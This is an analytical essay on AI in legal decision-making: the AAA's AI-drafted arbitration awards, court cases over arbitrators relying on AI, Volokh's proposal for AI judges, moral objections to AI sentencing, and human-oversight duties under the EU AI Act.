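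The equal answers to the normative questions also call for some caution, because a model that sees a black defendant and a white defendant side by side can easily recognise the comparison and treat them alike. A judge would give it one defendant at a time, and the defendant's race might show only in how he speaks. Before using such a tool, a court could take past defendants' statements, rewrite each one in standard English without changing what it says, and run both versions separately. If the tool recommended longer sentences for the original statements, the court would know that it was adding prison time for the way a person talks.

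## The AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Most of the models in those experiments decided invented cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private non-profit that runs arbitrations for a fee, began offering a system that drafts decisions in live disputes. The system first handled construction cases that have two parties and need no witnesses, and by late 2026 it also handled other commercial disputes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes this as the first time a major arbitration body has used AI to generate awards (arbitrators' decisions).

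Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, led the AAA while it built the system. In *The surprising case for AI judges*, a February 2026 interview with The Verge, she described the system as 20 or more AI agents, with some sorting out the parties' claims, others reasoning about them, and others drafting the award. According to *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), the system runs on OpenAI's models. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

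### From the claim to the signature

Suppose a builder orders steel beams for delivery on 1 March. They arrive three weeks late, and the builder wants $40,000 for the days its crew stood idle. The supplier says the builder caused the delay by changing the drawings.

Under the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the builder files a short account of the dispute online and pays $2,500. The supplier then has ten business days to agree to the process and respond. If the supplier refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration if the companies' contract already requires it. If the supplier agrees, both companies have consented to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator will review and finalise.

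Each side then sends in its arguments and documents. The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and asks whether it has understood them. If it has overlooked an email about the new drawings, the supplier can point that out. McCormack said she had at first underrated this stage. When she reviewed other courts' work in Michigan, she often found that judges had ignored an issue a party had raised.

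The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's list, and either side can object to its choice. Next it writes a summary of the case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and both companies can comment. The arbitrator reads the summary and the comments and edits the list of issues. The AI analyses each issue, she responds to the analysis, and the AI drafts an award, such as $25,000 to the builder, with brief reasons. She can approve, change or rewrite any part before she signs. Her deadline is five business days after the parties' chance to comment ends. Once the award is out, she can correct a typing or arithmetic mistake but can't reconsider who should have won.

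The companies never see the AI's analysis or its draft. The American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator* says the platform is "not a black box", yet the supplier can't find out whether the $25,000 was the software's figure or the arbitrator's. One reason to keep the draft private is that a losing party would be tempted to challenge any award that departed from a draft in its favour. But the defendants in Malaysia could at least see the number the software had given the magistrate.

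The web page also says that the AI does not make case decisions on its own and acts mainly as a tool for analysis and summaries. That is hard to reconcile with the "preliminary decision" in the rules, because the software proposes who should win and how much the loser should pay. It stays out of the deciding role only if the arbitrator genuinely reviews what it proposes.

### What the human still reads

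Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, told Feiner that an undecided judge should not ask AI for a draft opinion to see how she reacts to it. He thought that came too close to letting the AI reach the answer first, and that she might then play down evidence against that answer. The AAA's arbitrator is in a somewhat better position, because she works through the issues before she sees a draft. But she does so with the AI's summaries in front of her, whereas in an ordinary case she might start with hundreds of pages of documents.

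Much of the time saved presumably comes from that difference. The arbitrator saves less time if she reads all the documents anyway, but if she doesn't, she may miss whatever the summaries left out. The parties' corrections help, because each company has a strong reason to notice when its best document is missing. Neither company can correct the later analysis, so only the arbitrator can catch a mistake there.

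The AAA told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI's judgment as with another human's. Even if that is right, two arbitrators can agree and both be wrong. Some of the agreement could also be deference, if the humans had already seen the AI's answer. A fairer test would be to give two groups of arbitrators the same file, show only one group the AI's draft, and compare their awards.

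### One case and several percentages

The public figures on the system's performance all come from the AAA:

| Measure | The AAA's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | One by February 2026 | McCormack's count |
| Time to an award | 30 to 45 days, down from 60 to 75 | Projection |
| Time saved | 20% to 25% | "Early results" |
| Cost saved | 35% to 45% | Early testing |
| Quality compared with human arbitrators | "Excellent" | McCormack's description of an outside test |

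The two claims about time don't agree. Saving 20% to 25% of 60 to 75 days would leave 45 to 60 days, which is longer than the projection. The AAA's deadlines allow even more time, since the response, the three rounds of documents and the award can together take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting time for comments on the summary. Parties would have to file early to finish in 30 days.

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) says the reported savings come from early testing, which makes sense because the system had received only one case by February. McCormack said cases were coming in slowly because both sides must agree to use the system and contracts did not yet mention AI arbitration. In December 2026, the AAA advertised the savings on its web page but did not give a number of cases.

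John Choi, a law professor, ran the outside test, in which the AAA allowed him to compare the system with human arbitrators. McCormack gave no figures from it in the interview. Until more real cases have finished, the AAA's experience shows that a careful institution is willing to try an AI arbitrator, but it provides little evidence about whether the awards are good.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

Parties who opt in to the AAA's system know that AI will help decide their case. A consumer named LaPaglia said that an arbitrator had used AI on his case without asking him. He had brought a claim against Valve, which runs the Steam games store, and the sole arbitrator ruled for Valve in January 2025. In April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

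SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* lists LaPaglia's evidence. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays, and had said he wanted to finish before a trip. He had also mentioned using ChatGPT for other writing. The award contained claims that neither side had put in evidence, including some about the games platform Roblox and about Chinese competition. LaPaglia's side also asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the award, and it answered that an AI probably had.

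The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a law blog post, calls the claim "iffy" partly because of the last item, ChatGPT's opinion. Chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text, so that opinion is very weak evidence. The unsupported facts are better evidence that something went wrong, though an arbitrator who follows the games industry could have added them from memory. The speed proves little, since a lawyer can write 29 pages in two weeks.

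The court dismissed the case on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* points out that the judge therefore never decided whether the arbitrator had relied on AI, or how much reliance would be too much.

A Canadian court had an easier case because the AI's mistakes were obvious. On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which AI had invented every legal citation, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court said that AI may assist an arbitrator but must not drive the decision. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect over-reliance when there are no such mistakes. The appeal judges in Esquel would have had the same difficulty without the chatbot's leftover line.

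The AAA's system removes the secrecy, but it doesn't make the human arbitrator's work easier to check. Parties who use the system agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness in any related lawsuit. If the supplier suspects that she signed the draft after five minutes, it can't make her explain what she did.

### Who agreed to the machine

The usual defence of AI in arbitration is that the parties chose it. *International Arbitration*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, calls consent one of arbitration's main pillars. Since an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, the builder and the supplier can also agree that she will start from an AI's draft. If they dislike the result, they can write a different clause into their next contract.

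This is much less convincing for someone who buys a refrigerator. The Verge's interviewer told McCormack that he had accepted an arbitration clause with his refrigerator and couldn't negotiate a different one if the arbitrator treated him badly. An employee may have to accept a clause to get a job. The AAA's opt-in rule would protect such people if they could refuse the AI once a dispute began. But the rules also let parties agree in advance, and McCormack expected cases to arrive as companies put AI arbitration into their contracts. A customer could then consent by accepting terms of service without reading them.

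McCormack answered that consumers are more likely to get a hearing in arbitration than in court, where many lose because they missed a procedural rule. She also said the AAA checks that companies' consumer clauses are fair before it accepts their cases. Those may be good reasons to think arbitration serves consumers well, but they don't show that consumers agreed to it. A company that wants to rely on consent should ask the customer again after the dispute has started, when the customer can refuse without losing anything.

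Criminal defendants can already plead guilty and, in many courts, give up their right to a jury, but there are problems with letting the 19-year-old burglar choose between a judge and a sentencing program. One problem is that he would choose under threat of prison. If the program were known to be milder with young men, he would pick it for that reason, and an older defendant would pick the judge. Even if the prosecutor also had a say, the victims and the public would not have agreed to anything. A more basic problem is that the burglar can't avoid the court by refusing both options, the way the builder can avoid arbitration by not signing the contract.

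### Money and blame

The size of the loss is a good reason for more careful review, but it doesn't separate arbitration from punishment. Arbitration also seems safer for AI because the loser usually pays money, and a company can insure against a bad award or recover from it, while nobody can give a prisoner back a lost year. But McCormack herself told Feiner that one dispute can force a small business to close, and a dismissed employee may need the money for rent. Many criminal sentences are also only fines, such as a $300 fine for shoplifting, which is less than the builder's claim but comes with a conviction.

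Blame is a better way to distinguish an arbitrator's award from a criminal sentence. A criminal sentence condemns the offender, whereas an award of $25,000 for late steel settles who bears a loss, and the supplier may have done nothing worse than misread a delivery date.

Punitive damages make this difference less clear because they are a sum beyond compensation, meant to punish the loser and deter others. American arbitrators can sometimes award them, and the US Supreme Court upheld such an award against a brokerage firm in *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995). The AAA's AI rules allow the draft award to include "damages" but don't mention punitive damages.

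Suppose the supplier forged the certificates for the steel's strength, and the AI drafts an award of $40,000 in compensation and $200,000 in punitive damages. The invoices may support the first figure. The second depends on how dishonest the supplier was and how much money would deter other suppliers, which are questions for a sentencing judge. The parties chose arbitration and only money is at stake, but part of the award is now a punishment. The AAA could keep such claims out of the system, or have the human arbitrator set the punitive damages before she sees any draft. It already has a reason to keep them out. According to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), the AAA considers the tool "not suitable" for complex disputes with live witnesses, and an accusation of forgery will often need witnesses.

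### Procedures that the parties can change

The builder and the supplier can also choose much of their own procedure. They can pause the case for 30 days, take it off the platform, or ask for a non-binding award. They can skip the hearing and keep their documents confidential, since few other people have an interest in who pays for the steel.

A worker who says her manager dismissed her for complaining about harassment has less to gain from that freedom. Her employer keeps most of the records, and her best evidence may be what colleagues heard. A procedure limited to documents could favour the employer even if the AI read every page perfectly, so she would need the right to insist on witnesses.

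In a criminal case, people other than the parties have a stake in the procedure. McCormack thinks AI arbitration will never suit cases in which the government accuses someone and wants to take away their liberty. She wants those cases heard in public courtrooms by judges the public has appointed or elected. Her reason would still apply if the software made fewer mistakes than judges. Anthropic's policy similarly allows reviewed AI recommendations for arbitrators but not for sentencing judges. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, treats some AI for private dispute resolution as high-risk, as it does AI for courts.

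### What a criminal court could borrow

Before the AAA's system could support even a sentence recommender, a court would need several safeguards that the AAA promises and some that it doesn't. The defendant would have to know about the software in advance, be able to correct its account of his case, and be free to refuse it without getting a harsher sentence. The judge would have to read the evidence herself and have enough time to reject the software's draft. Outsiders would have to test the recommendations on real cases and publish the results. Unlike the AAA, the court should also show the defence the draft, because a prison sentence is too serious for the defendant to have to guess which parts came from a machine.

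Two features do the most to make the AAA's use of AI easier to accept: an arbitrator's power comes from an agreement between equals, and her decision is a private matter that blames nobody. A criminal court could not reproduce either feature, so the AI's success in construction disputes would be weak evidence for letting software propose prison terms.

The correction stage doesn't depend on any of them. If an AI summary of the burglary file left out the alleged threat to the younger man's brother, his lawyer could have it added before the judge read the summary, and the software would never have to suggest a sentence.

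## The proposal to appoint AI judges, and the moral objections

The American Arbitration Association has a human arbitrator sign every award its software drafts, and Bridget McCormack thinks such software will never suit criminal cases. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that courts could eventually do without human judges. He wrote that a legal system should in principle accept a program as a judge if its written opinions persuade expert evaluators at least as often as human judges' opinions do. He offered this as a thought experiment and acknowledged that people might never build such a program. Language models now write fluent legal prose, so the proposal is less hypothetical than it was in 2019.

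### A blind contest

Volokh's "Modified John Henry Test" compares software with ordinary practitioners. John Henry, in American folklore, was a railway worker who raced a steam drill, beat it and died of the effort. Volokh points out that the railway had little reason to care who won, because it couldn't hire a team of John Henrys and only needed a drill that was better value than its average workers. In his test, a program and, say, ten judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of retired judges then decides which opinions it finds persuasive, without knowing who wrote them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average judge.

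Volokh argues from this contest to AI judges in four steps. People should assess a judge by her decisions, whatever process produces them, just as patients should use a program that diagnoses illness reliably without asking whether it is truly intelligent. They should compare the program with real judges, who make mistakes, rather than with a perfect one. They should measure the quality of an opinion by how persuasive it is. And once software drafts opinions that judges almost never have to change, the courts should promote it to judge, as a law firm promotes an associate to partner and stops checking each of her briefs.

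He chose persuasion because lawyers disagree about what is fair, wise or correct, so the organisers of the contest would often have no answer key. An evaluator can still say whether an opinion convinced her that the result was right. For Volokh this includes discretionary matters, such as "what sentence is proper given the circumstances". He also gives the method as a formula. Let R be the set of possible results, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the program can write for result r, and P the persuasiveness of an opinion. The program chooses the result in R with the highest value of

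P(M(r))

For the 19-year-old burglar, R might contain a community order, eighteen months in prison, and two years in prison. The program would write the best opinion it could for each, estimate how persuasive the panel would find it, and impose the sentence whose opinion it rated most persuasive.

Fact-finding needs a different contest, because a persuasive account of who broke the window may be false. Volokh would show the program and the judges recorded testimony from cases where the organisers already know who lied, then count the correct answers from each. He accepts that most American courts could not have AI judges without a constitutional amendment. He also expects businesses to try AI arbitration long before the public is willing to force AI judges on criminal defendants.

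### Persuasive opinions for different sentences

Volokh's essay is mostly about legal opinions in general, with fairly little on sentencing. He cites a prediction that algorithms will handle most sentencing, and notes that a computer could already apply sentencing guidelines, although someone would still have to decide what part the offender played and choose a sentence within the range. He also asks why it should matter that an AI sentencing judge can't feel compassion if a blind panel finds its results more compassionate than a human's.

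Persuasion is a weaker test for a prison term than for a point of law. A good writer could defend eighteen months for the younger burglar by stressing the threat to his brother, or thirty months by stressing the planning and the stolen ring. A retired judge might find either opinion convincing if she read only that one. The organisers could check this by giving half the panel the program's opinion for eighteen months and the other half its opinion for thirty. If both halves were persuaded, the contest would show that the program writes well, and the young man's extra year in prison would depend on which opinion scored slightly higher.

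The problem gets worse as the software improves. An opinion that convinces an experienced judge is decent evidence of a sound result when the writer argues about as well as she does. A writer who argues far better may also convince her with bad arguments. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation, and that if they are persuaded, they have accepted the reasoning. He asks what more anyone could reasonably want from an opinion. One answer is that the judges should still accept it after reading the best opinion for a different sentence.

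Volokh warns that a hacker who alters the program could affect every case it decides, whereas a criminal who bribes a judge corrupts only that judge. Litigants might also discover words that make the program rule for them for no legal reason. He suggests having several differently designed programs vote on factual questions, which would make a fault in any one of them less dangerous.

### Different judges, different sentences

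The best practical argument for replacing human judges is that they don't treat people very equally. Volokh notes that they can be swayed by prejudices about race, sex and class, by good looks or charisma, by friendships with lawyers, and by the wish to be re-elected. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a separate problem, unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. One judge may be harsher than her colleagues in every case or only towards certain offenders, or harsher than usual on a bad day.

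American and Israeli judges have given very different sentences when researchers showed them identical files, and Virginia's judges also clearly differed in how often they kept low-risk offenders out of custody. In the hypothetical case of five judges who proposed 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime, any two differ by four years on average, which is half the average sentence. An offender who gets the longer sentence did nothing to deserve the extra years, and usually no one will find out that another judge would have given him less time.

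Inconsistency is only one part of error, however. If there is a right sentence, then

average squared error = (average sentence − right sentence)² + variance of the sentences

The variance measures how spread out the sentences are. A program that always gives the same sentence has zero variance, but it can still do worse than the judges, as the hypothetical model did when it always gave ten years and the right sentence was six. Replacing judges with software reduces error only if the software removes more error from inconsistency than it adds from bias.

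Volokh thinks bias is easier to find in software, because a court can run the same case twice, changing only the defendant's race, and have the developers correct any difference. Nobody can reliably test a human judge this way, because she would notice that she had just decided the same case. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the general argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines would be an improvement. They say it doesn't fully account for the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. A court can also reduce disparity without appointing an AI judge, through guidelines, appeals, or a program that shows a judge what her colleagues would have done.

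### A sentence with nobody behind it

The disparity argument assumes that a sentence can be more or less accurate. Antony Duff, a British philosopher of criminal law, sees punishment as a form of communication. The court tells the burglar that he wronged the family, and uses the severity of the sentence to convey how badly. The court hopes he will come to see this for himself, and serving the sentence can then be a kind of apology. Duff's theory requires the court to treat the burglar as someone who can understand and respond to blame, and it also seems to require someone who blames him.

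On this view, if a program prints "your offence was a serious betrayal of trust", nobody has condemned the offender, just as nobody is sorry when a recorded voice at a railway station apologises for a late train. Volokh's account of AI judges adds to the difficulty, because he wants the program to give reasons that support its result even if they are not a true account of how it reached that result. He admits that an AI judge could be neither sincere nor insincere.

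The best reply is that the state condemns the offender and the judge only speaks for it. A judge who thinks a drug law foolish may still pass a sentence under it, and the offender is still condemned. If a legislature adopted the program's sentences as its own by law, the condemnation could come from the legislature.

That works well for the message that burglary is wrong, which a legislature can endorse in advance for everybody, but less well for the message that this 19-year-old is blameworthy enough to deserve two years in prison. Legislators have never heard of him, and nobody else has considered how much the threat to his brother excuses him. A judge who dislikes the law has at least thought about what the defendant did. The objection to a program that sentences alone is therefore fairly strong for anyone who thinks punishment is meant to condemn, though someone who thinks its only purpose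 is to reduce crime can ignore it.

### The standing to condemn

Blame can be accurate and still come from the wrong person. If a stranger on a bus tells you that you are neglecting your mother, he may be right, but you can fairly answer that it is none of his business. Duff and others argue that a criminal court has standing because it speaks for a community to which the offender belongs, and whose laws also bind the judges. A program isn't a member of that community, since it can't be burgled or sent to prison.

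Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine discovering that the US Chief Justice was a machine. In a passage that Volokh quotes, they draw on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that people learn to follow rules by growing up among others who follow them. An AI judge would have had no childhood and no shared history with the people it judged, so it is hard to see such a judge as a true participant in rule-following.

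Volokh answers with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies programmed legal rules. Judge Robby generates millions of opinions and screens them against past cases, which hardly looks like following rules. If evaluators find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby. This is a good answer to doubts that a program could apply the law correctly, but it doesn't address whether the program has the standing to sentence anyone. A French professor might know English sentencing law better than any judge in Leeds, but that wouldn't give her the right to sentence a burglar there.

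A foreigner could acquire the right to sentence people if the proper authorities appointed her. Some small countries appoint foreign judges, and their sentences count even though the judges grew up elsewhere. Lifelong membership in the community therefore can't be essential, and lawful appointment seems to matter most. A defender of AI judges can say that a constitutional amendment would appoint a program in the same way. The comparison isn't perfect, because a foreign judge has to obey the local law while she lives there and can imagine being on trial there herself. But it makes the objection that a program doesn't belong to the community a good deal weaker. Much of what remains is a demand that voters or their representatives agree to AI judges before anyone appoints them.

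### Mercy and equal treatment

In 1968 the Russian songwriter Yuliy Kim wrote a song for two lawyers who had defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Volokh, who translates part of it, says it criticises the judges for failing, as people, to understand other people. Many people would make a similar objection to an AI judge, and might add that mercy has to come from someone who can be moved.

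Volokh answers that defendants need merciful judgments, whether or not the judge is merciful. His panel could choose the most compassionate decisions as well as the most correct ones. He thinks that if the program won, it would be odd to prefer a judge who felt more compassion but showed less in her sentences. The rigidity that Katz and Zamir found in language models suggests that a program might lose such a contest today, but this doesn't affect his argument about a program that could win.

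The strength of this reply depends on what mercy means. The 19-year-old is owed a shorter sentence because the threat to his brother makes him less to blame, though such a reduction is sometimes called merciful. A program could learn to take such facts into account. In a stricter sense, mercy goes to people who aren't owed it. Suppose the 35-year-old who planned the burglary has no excuse and deserves two years. He breaks down in court when his daughter speaks, and the judge gives him eighteen months. If a program took off six months whenever a defendant's daughter spoke, the reduction would be a rule, and every such defendant could demand it.

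Mercy in the strict sense, however, makes sentences unequal almost by definition. The next man may have no daughter, or a judge who had a bad morning, and the people who move judges are often the attractive or well-spoken ones. Anyone who values this kind of mercy has to accept some unfairness and can't regard all variation between similar cases as an error. Volokh's contest can't settle whether the mercy justifies the unfairness, because the organisers would have to decide what to ask the panel before it began.

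### Punishing someone for a machine's mistake

Suppose a sentencing program mixes up two criminal records and sentences a 19-year-old to six years in prison instead of one. By the time anyone notices, he has served three years. He and his family will probably want to blame someone, but no judge chose the sentence and the programmers could not have predicted the mistake.

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes a similar problem with machines that cause harm, such as self-driving cars. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, argues as follows:

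1. When an agent causes harm, people look for a culpable agent to punish, and many philosophers think they are right to do so.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more harm.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or the people who make them.
4. Robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers often won't have intended the harm or been reckless about it.
5. People will therefore look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it.

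Danaher calls the result a retribution gap. His evidence that people want to punish includes experiments in which they punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off. People in experiments also set penalties by how blameworthy the offender was, even when they claimed to care more about deterrence. He argues that compensation is easier to arrange than retribution. A law could make a car manufacturer pay for every injury its cars cause, whether or not it was at fault, but it couldn't make a faultless manufacturer guilty.

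A strict retributivist may deny that there is a gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped a punishment they deserve. Danaher accepts this but says the unsatisfied desire to punish is still dangerous, because people may pick a scapegoat. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the desire itself. It classes the intuitions behind the gap as deontological, meaning they treat some acts as right or wrong apart from their consequences, and offers a debunking argument against them. Such an argument explains where a belief came from in a way that gives no reason to think it is true.

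Danaher's argument applies only partly to machines that punish. A wrongful sentence, like a car crash, leaves a victim who wants someone to blame. But a crash is an accident, whereas the state would have installed the sentencing program to imprison people, knowing that some sentences were bound to be wrong. That makes it easier to hold senior officials responsible, much as an army holds commanders responsible for their troops. Danaher discusses this kind of responsibility for companies that release robots, and warns that it can fit poorly with people's sense of who is to blame.

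The gap would also be a smaller change than it seems, because human judges are hardly ever punished for honest mistakes. If a human judge had confused the two records, the young man could have been angry with her, but she probably wouldn't have been punished. With an AI judge, though, there would be no person who could be told what she had done to him and be ashamed of it.

Danaher warns that companies could avoid blame by exploiting people's tendency to treat machines as if they had minds. In some experiments, people blamed a robot more when it acted more independently or looked more human. Much the same could happen in courts. If a ministry gave its sentencing program a name, a face and a robe, angry families might blame "the judge" and forget that the ministry had bought it.

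### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Lawyers have tried to turn some of these worries into a right to a human decision. The European Union put a version of this right into its data protection law, and American criminal law has been moving in the same direction. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reports that the American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for such a right and found each of them inadequate. Huq would rather have a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. For predictions, he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision."

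If a well-calibrated program gives each of a hundred defendants a 30% chance of reoffending, about thirty of them should reoffend. A defendant could enforce a right to a well-calibrated forecast, because records show who was arrested again. The right would make sense for someone facing a bail hearing, who gains little from a human whose guesses are worse.

Huq's proposal is less useful to someone facing a prison sentence. If a program gives the 19-year-old two years, no later event will show whether he deserved them. The proposal suits the forecasts used in sentencing but leaves open who should make the moral judgments. Huq's doubts still matter there, because people who want a human judge have to explain what the human adds.

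The most promising explanation is that a defendant should be able to argue with whoever decides his case. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia 2022) describes two versions of this idea. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought a court differs from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasons. If a machine can't respond to reasons, it isn't really adjudicating. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron sees the hearing as a form of respect, because it treats people as having their own view of how the law applies to them.

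Volokh would say that software responds to reasons if good arguments change its decisions in the right way, and that a program could be tested for this. That is a fair reply to Fuller, at least if responding to reasons means only that. It is less clear that it answers Waldron's point, because a defendant may want a member of the community to listen to him before the community locks him up, even if his speech would have changed a program's answer just as much.

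Shany (2023) examines the right to a human decision by asking how advocates have justified new human rights in the past. He identifies moral claims, an analysis of the problem the right is meant to solve, and broad political support. These criteria are mostly descriptive, so a right to a human decision could meet them because many governments wanted it, even if Huq is correct that the arguments for it are poor.

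### If every sentence were right

Only some of the objections would remain if a program always chose the right sentence, assuming that there is one. The objections also differ in whether they apply when the program only makes a recommendation to a judge.

| Objection | Against a program that never made a mistake | Against a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation needs someone who blames | Remains | Applies if the judge adopts the sentence without forming her own view |
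| Only the community may condemn | Remains, though lawful appointment would answer much of it | Hardly applies, since the judge passes sentence |
| Mercy needs someone who can be moved | Remains for mercy that nobody is owed | Applies partly, since seeing a number may make her less willing to depart from it |
| Nobody answers for a wrongful sentence | Disappears, since there would be none | Weaker, if she really reviews it |
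| A defendant should be heard by a person | Remains, if being heard matters apart from the result | Hardly applies, if she hears him |
| The program is prejudiced, or someone could hack it | Disappears | Applies |
| AI weighs competing values badly | Disappears | Applies |

*“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* makes the last of these objections, arguing that AI is particularly ill-suited to applying rules and balancing values, as judges often have to do. Unlike Waldron's point, this objection is about what AI can do, so better software could prove it wrong.

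Most of the objections that would apply even if the software were perfectly accurate are to letting it decide sentences. They don't apply to a judge who consults software, provided that she hears the defendant and makes up her own mind. The objections that apply most directly to recommendations are about errors, which developers may be able to reduce. A complete ban on suggested sentences is therefore harder to defend on principle than a ban on AI judges, and supporters of the complete ban have to rely more on the software's present faults and on the risk that busy people may review its suggestions carelessly.

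However, no test could show that the program is perfectly accurate. When judges reasonably disagree about what an offender deserves, claiming that the program is always right means taking one side.

### What people think of AI judges

Chen and colleagues asked a large sample of Americans how fair they found legal proceedings described in short written scenarios. In two experiments, the scenarios varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the party got a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. The cases involved consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing.

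People rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges. But a hearing raised the ratings of both, so participants evidently didn't think speaking to a machine was pointless. A decision that people could understand also narrowed the gap. In some comparisons, an AI judge that offered a hearing or a clearer decision was rated about as fair as a human judge who didn't. But a court could make the same improvements with a human judge, who would presumably then be rated fairer again.

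In an exploratory analysis, the gap seemed to come mainly from beliefs that human judges were more accurate and considered cases more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the party had a voice, or whether the judge understood his position, mattered less. This suggests that better software might remove the public's main worry, and that the objections philosophers find most interesting aren't the ones that most influence ordinary people.

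Opinions may also change as people get used to a technology. Volokh cites polls in which Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978, the year the first IVF baby was born. AI judges may not follow the same path, because IVF gave a child to couples who wanted one, while a sentencing program would send people to prison against their will. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warn in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) that AI judging could make the legal system harder to understand and more alienating and disillusioning. According to Volokh, they also expect the companies selling AI judges to publicise human judges' faults, which might reduce trust in the courts generally.

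Even if most people thought AI judges were fair, that wouldn't give them legitimacy, which here means the right to punish. A gang could run a court in a neighbourhood it controlled, listen patiently to both sides and give clear reasons. Residents might rate it as fairer than the official court, but it would still have no right to lock anyone up. A properly appointed judge may be legitimate even if she is widely hated, for instance for acquitting an unpopular defendant when the evidence is weak.

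Perceived fairness matters for a different reason. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and Volokh concedes that public rejection of AI judges might be reason enough not to have them, even if it were irrational. But public acceptance isn't enough to justify having them. The participants in the experiments read about a stranger's sentence, and most of them will never be sentenced themselves. If they are content for a program to sentence burglars, the policy might be popular, but the 19-year-old can still ask what gives the program the right to sentence him.

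## Accountability for an AI-assisted sentence

Most plans for AI in sentencing leave a human judge in charge. If the sentence is wrong, the offender needs to know who must correct it, and that can be hard to work out when software is involved.

Suppose a court service buys a program that compares a burglary case with past judgments and suggests a range for the sentence. A clerk enters the details on a form, and the judge sees the range. For the 19-year-old burglar it is 24 to 36 months, and she gives him 30. Months later his lawyer finds out that the form had no place to enter the threat to his brother, so the program left it out of the comparison. The judge had believed him about the threat but thought the range already allowed for it. Sentences in similar cases with such threats had been 12 to 20 months.

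Everyone involved has an excuse. The developer supplied the form that the court service ordered. The court service had paid outside experts to test the program, but nobody had asked them to try cases with threats. The judge used a tool that her own court had approved. JUSTICE (2025), a British law reform charity, places responsibility on everyone in the supply chain, from developers through purchasers to users. That seems right in general, but it won't help the burglar much if each of them can blame the next.

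### What European law would require

If the court is in the European Union, the program comes under the AI Act, which imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a set of facts. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives worked examples. None mentions sentencing, but one describes a similar system, which extracts the facts of repetitive cases, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the new decision based on how the old cases ended. The Commission counts this as high-risk and assesses the system as a whole, so a developer can't avoid the duties by splitting it into modules that look harmless separately. The burglary program would almost certainly be high-risk too.

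Much other court software falls outside the Act's high-risk category. Recital 61 excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities", such as removing names from judgments. The Commission also leaves out software that transcribes hearings, searches the evidence or assigns cases to judges by workload. Software that proofreads judgments may technically fall within the category, but the Act exempts software that only improves work a person has already finished.

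Whether software counts as high-risk depends roughly on how much it could influence the decision. A program that transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, but the Commission warns that this could change if the program also picks out the key arguments. Software that summarizes the burglary file could therefore be high-risk, although few people would call it a sentencing tool. That makes sense, because one missing fact can matter a great deal.

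A developer probably couldn't escape the duties by showing the range only after the judge has drafted her sentence. The Act exempts software that looks for deviations from earlier decisions and doesn't influence the finished human assessment without proper review. The Commission also exempts a program that checks a draft judgment for factual questions the judge has missed, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. But a range of months is a suggested answer, and the exceptions never cover systems that profile people.

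*Recital 61* also states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose but doesn't create a duty by itself. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's binding rule on human oversight, under which the developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret or disregard its output. The court must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

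In the burglary case, this would have required the developer to make the missing field clear to the judge. The Act is less helpful on automation bias. It requires only that the design enable her to "remain aware" of the bias, and a judge who knows that people defer to computers can still defer to this one.

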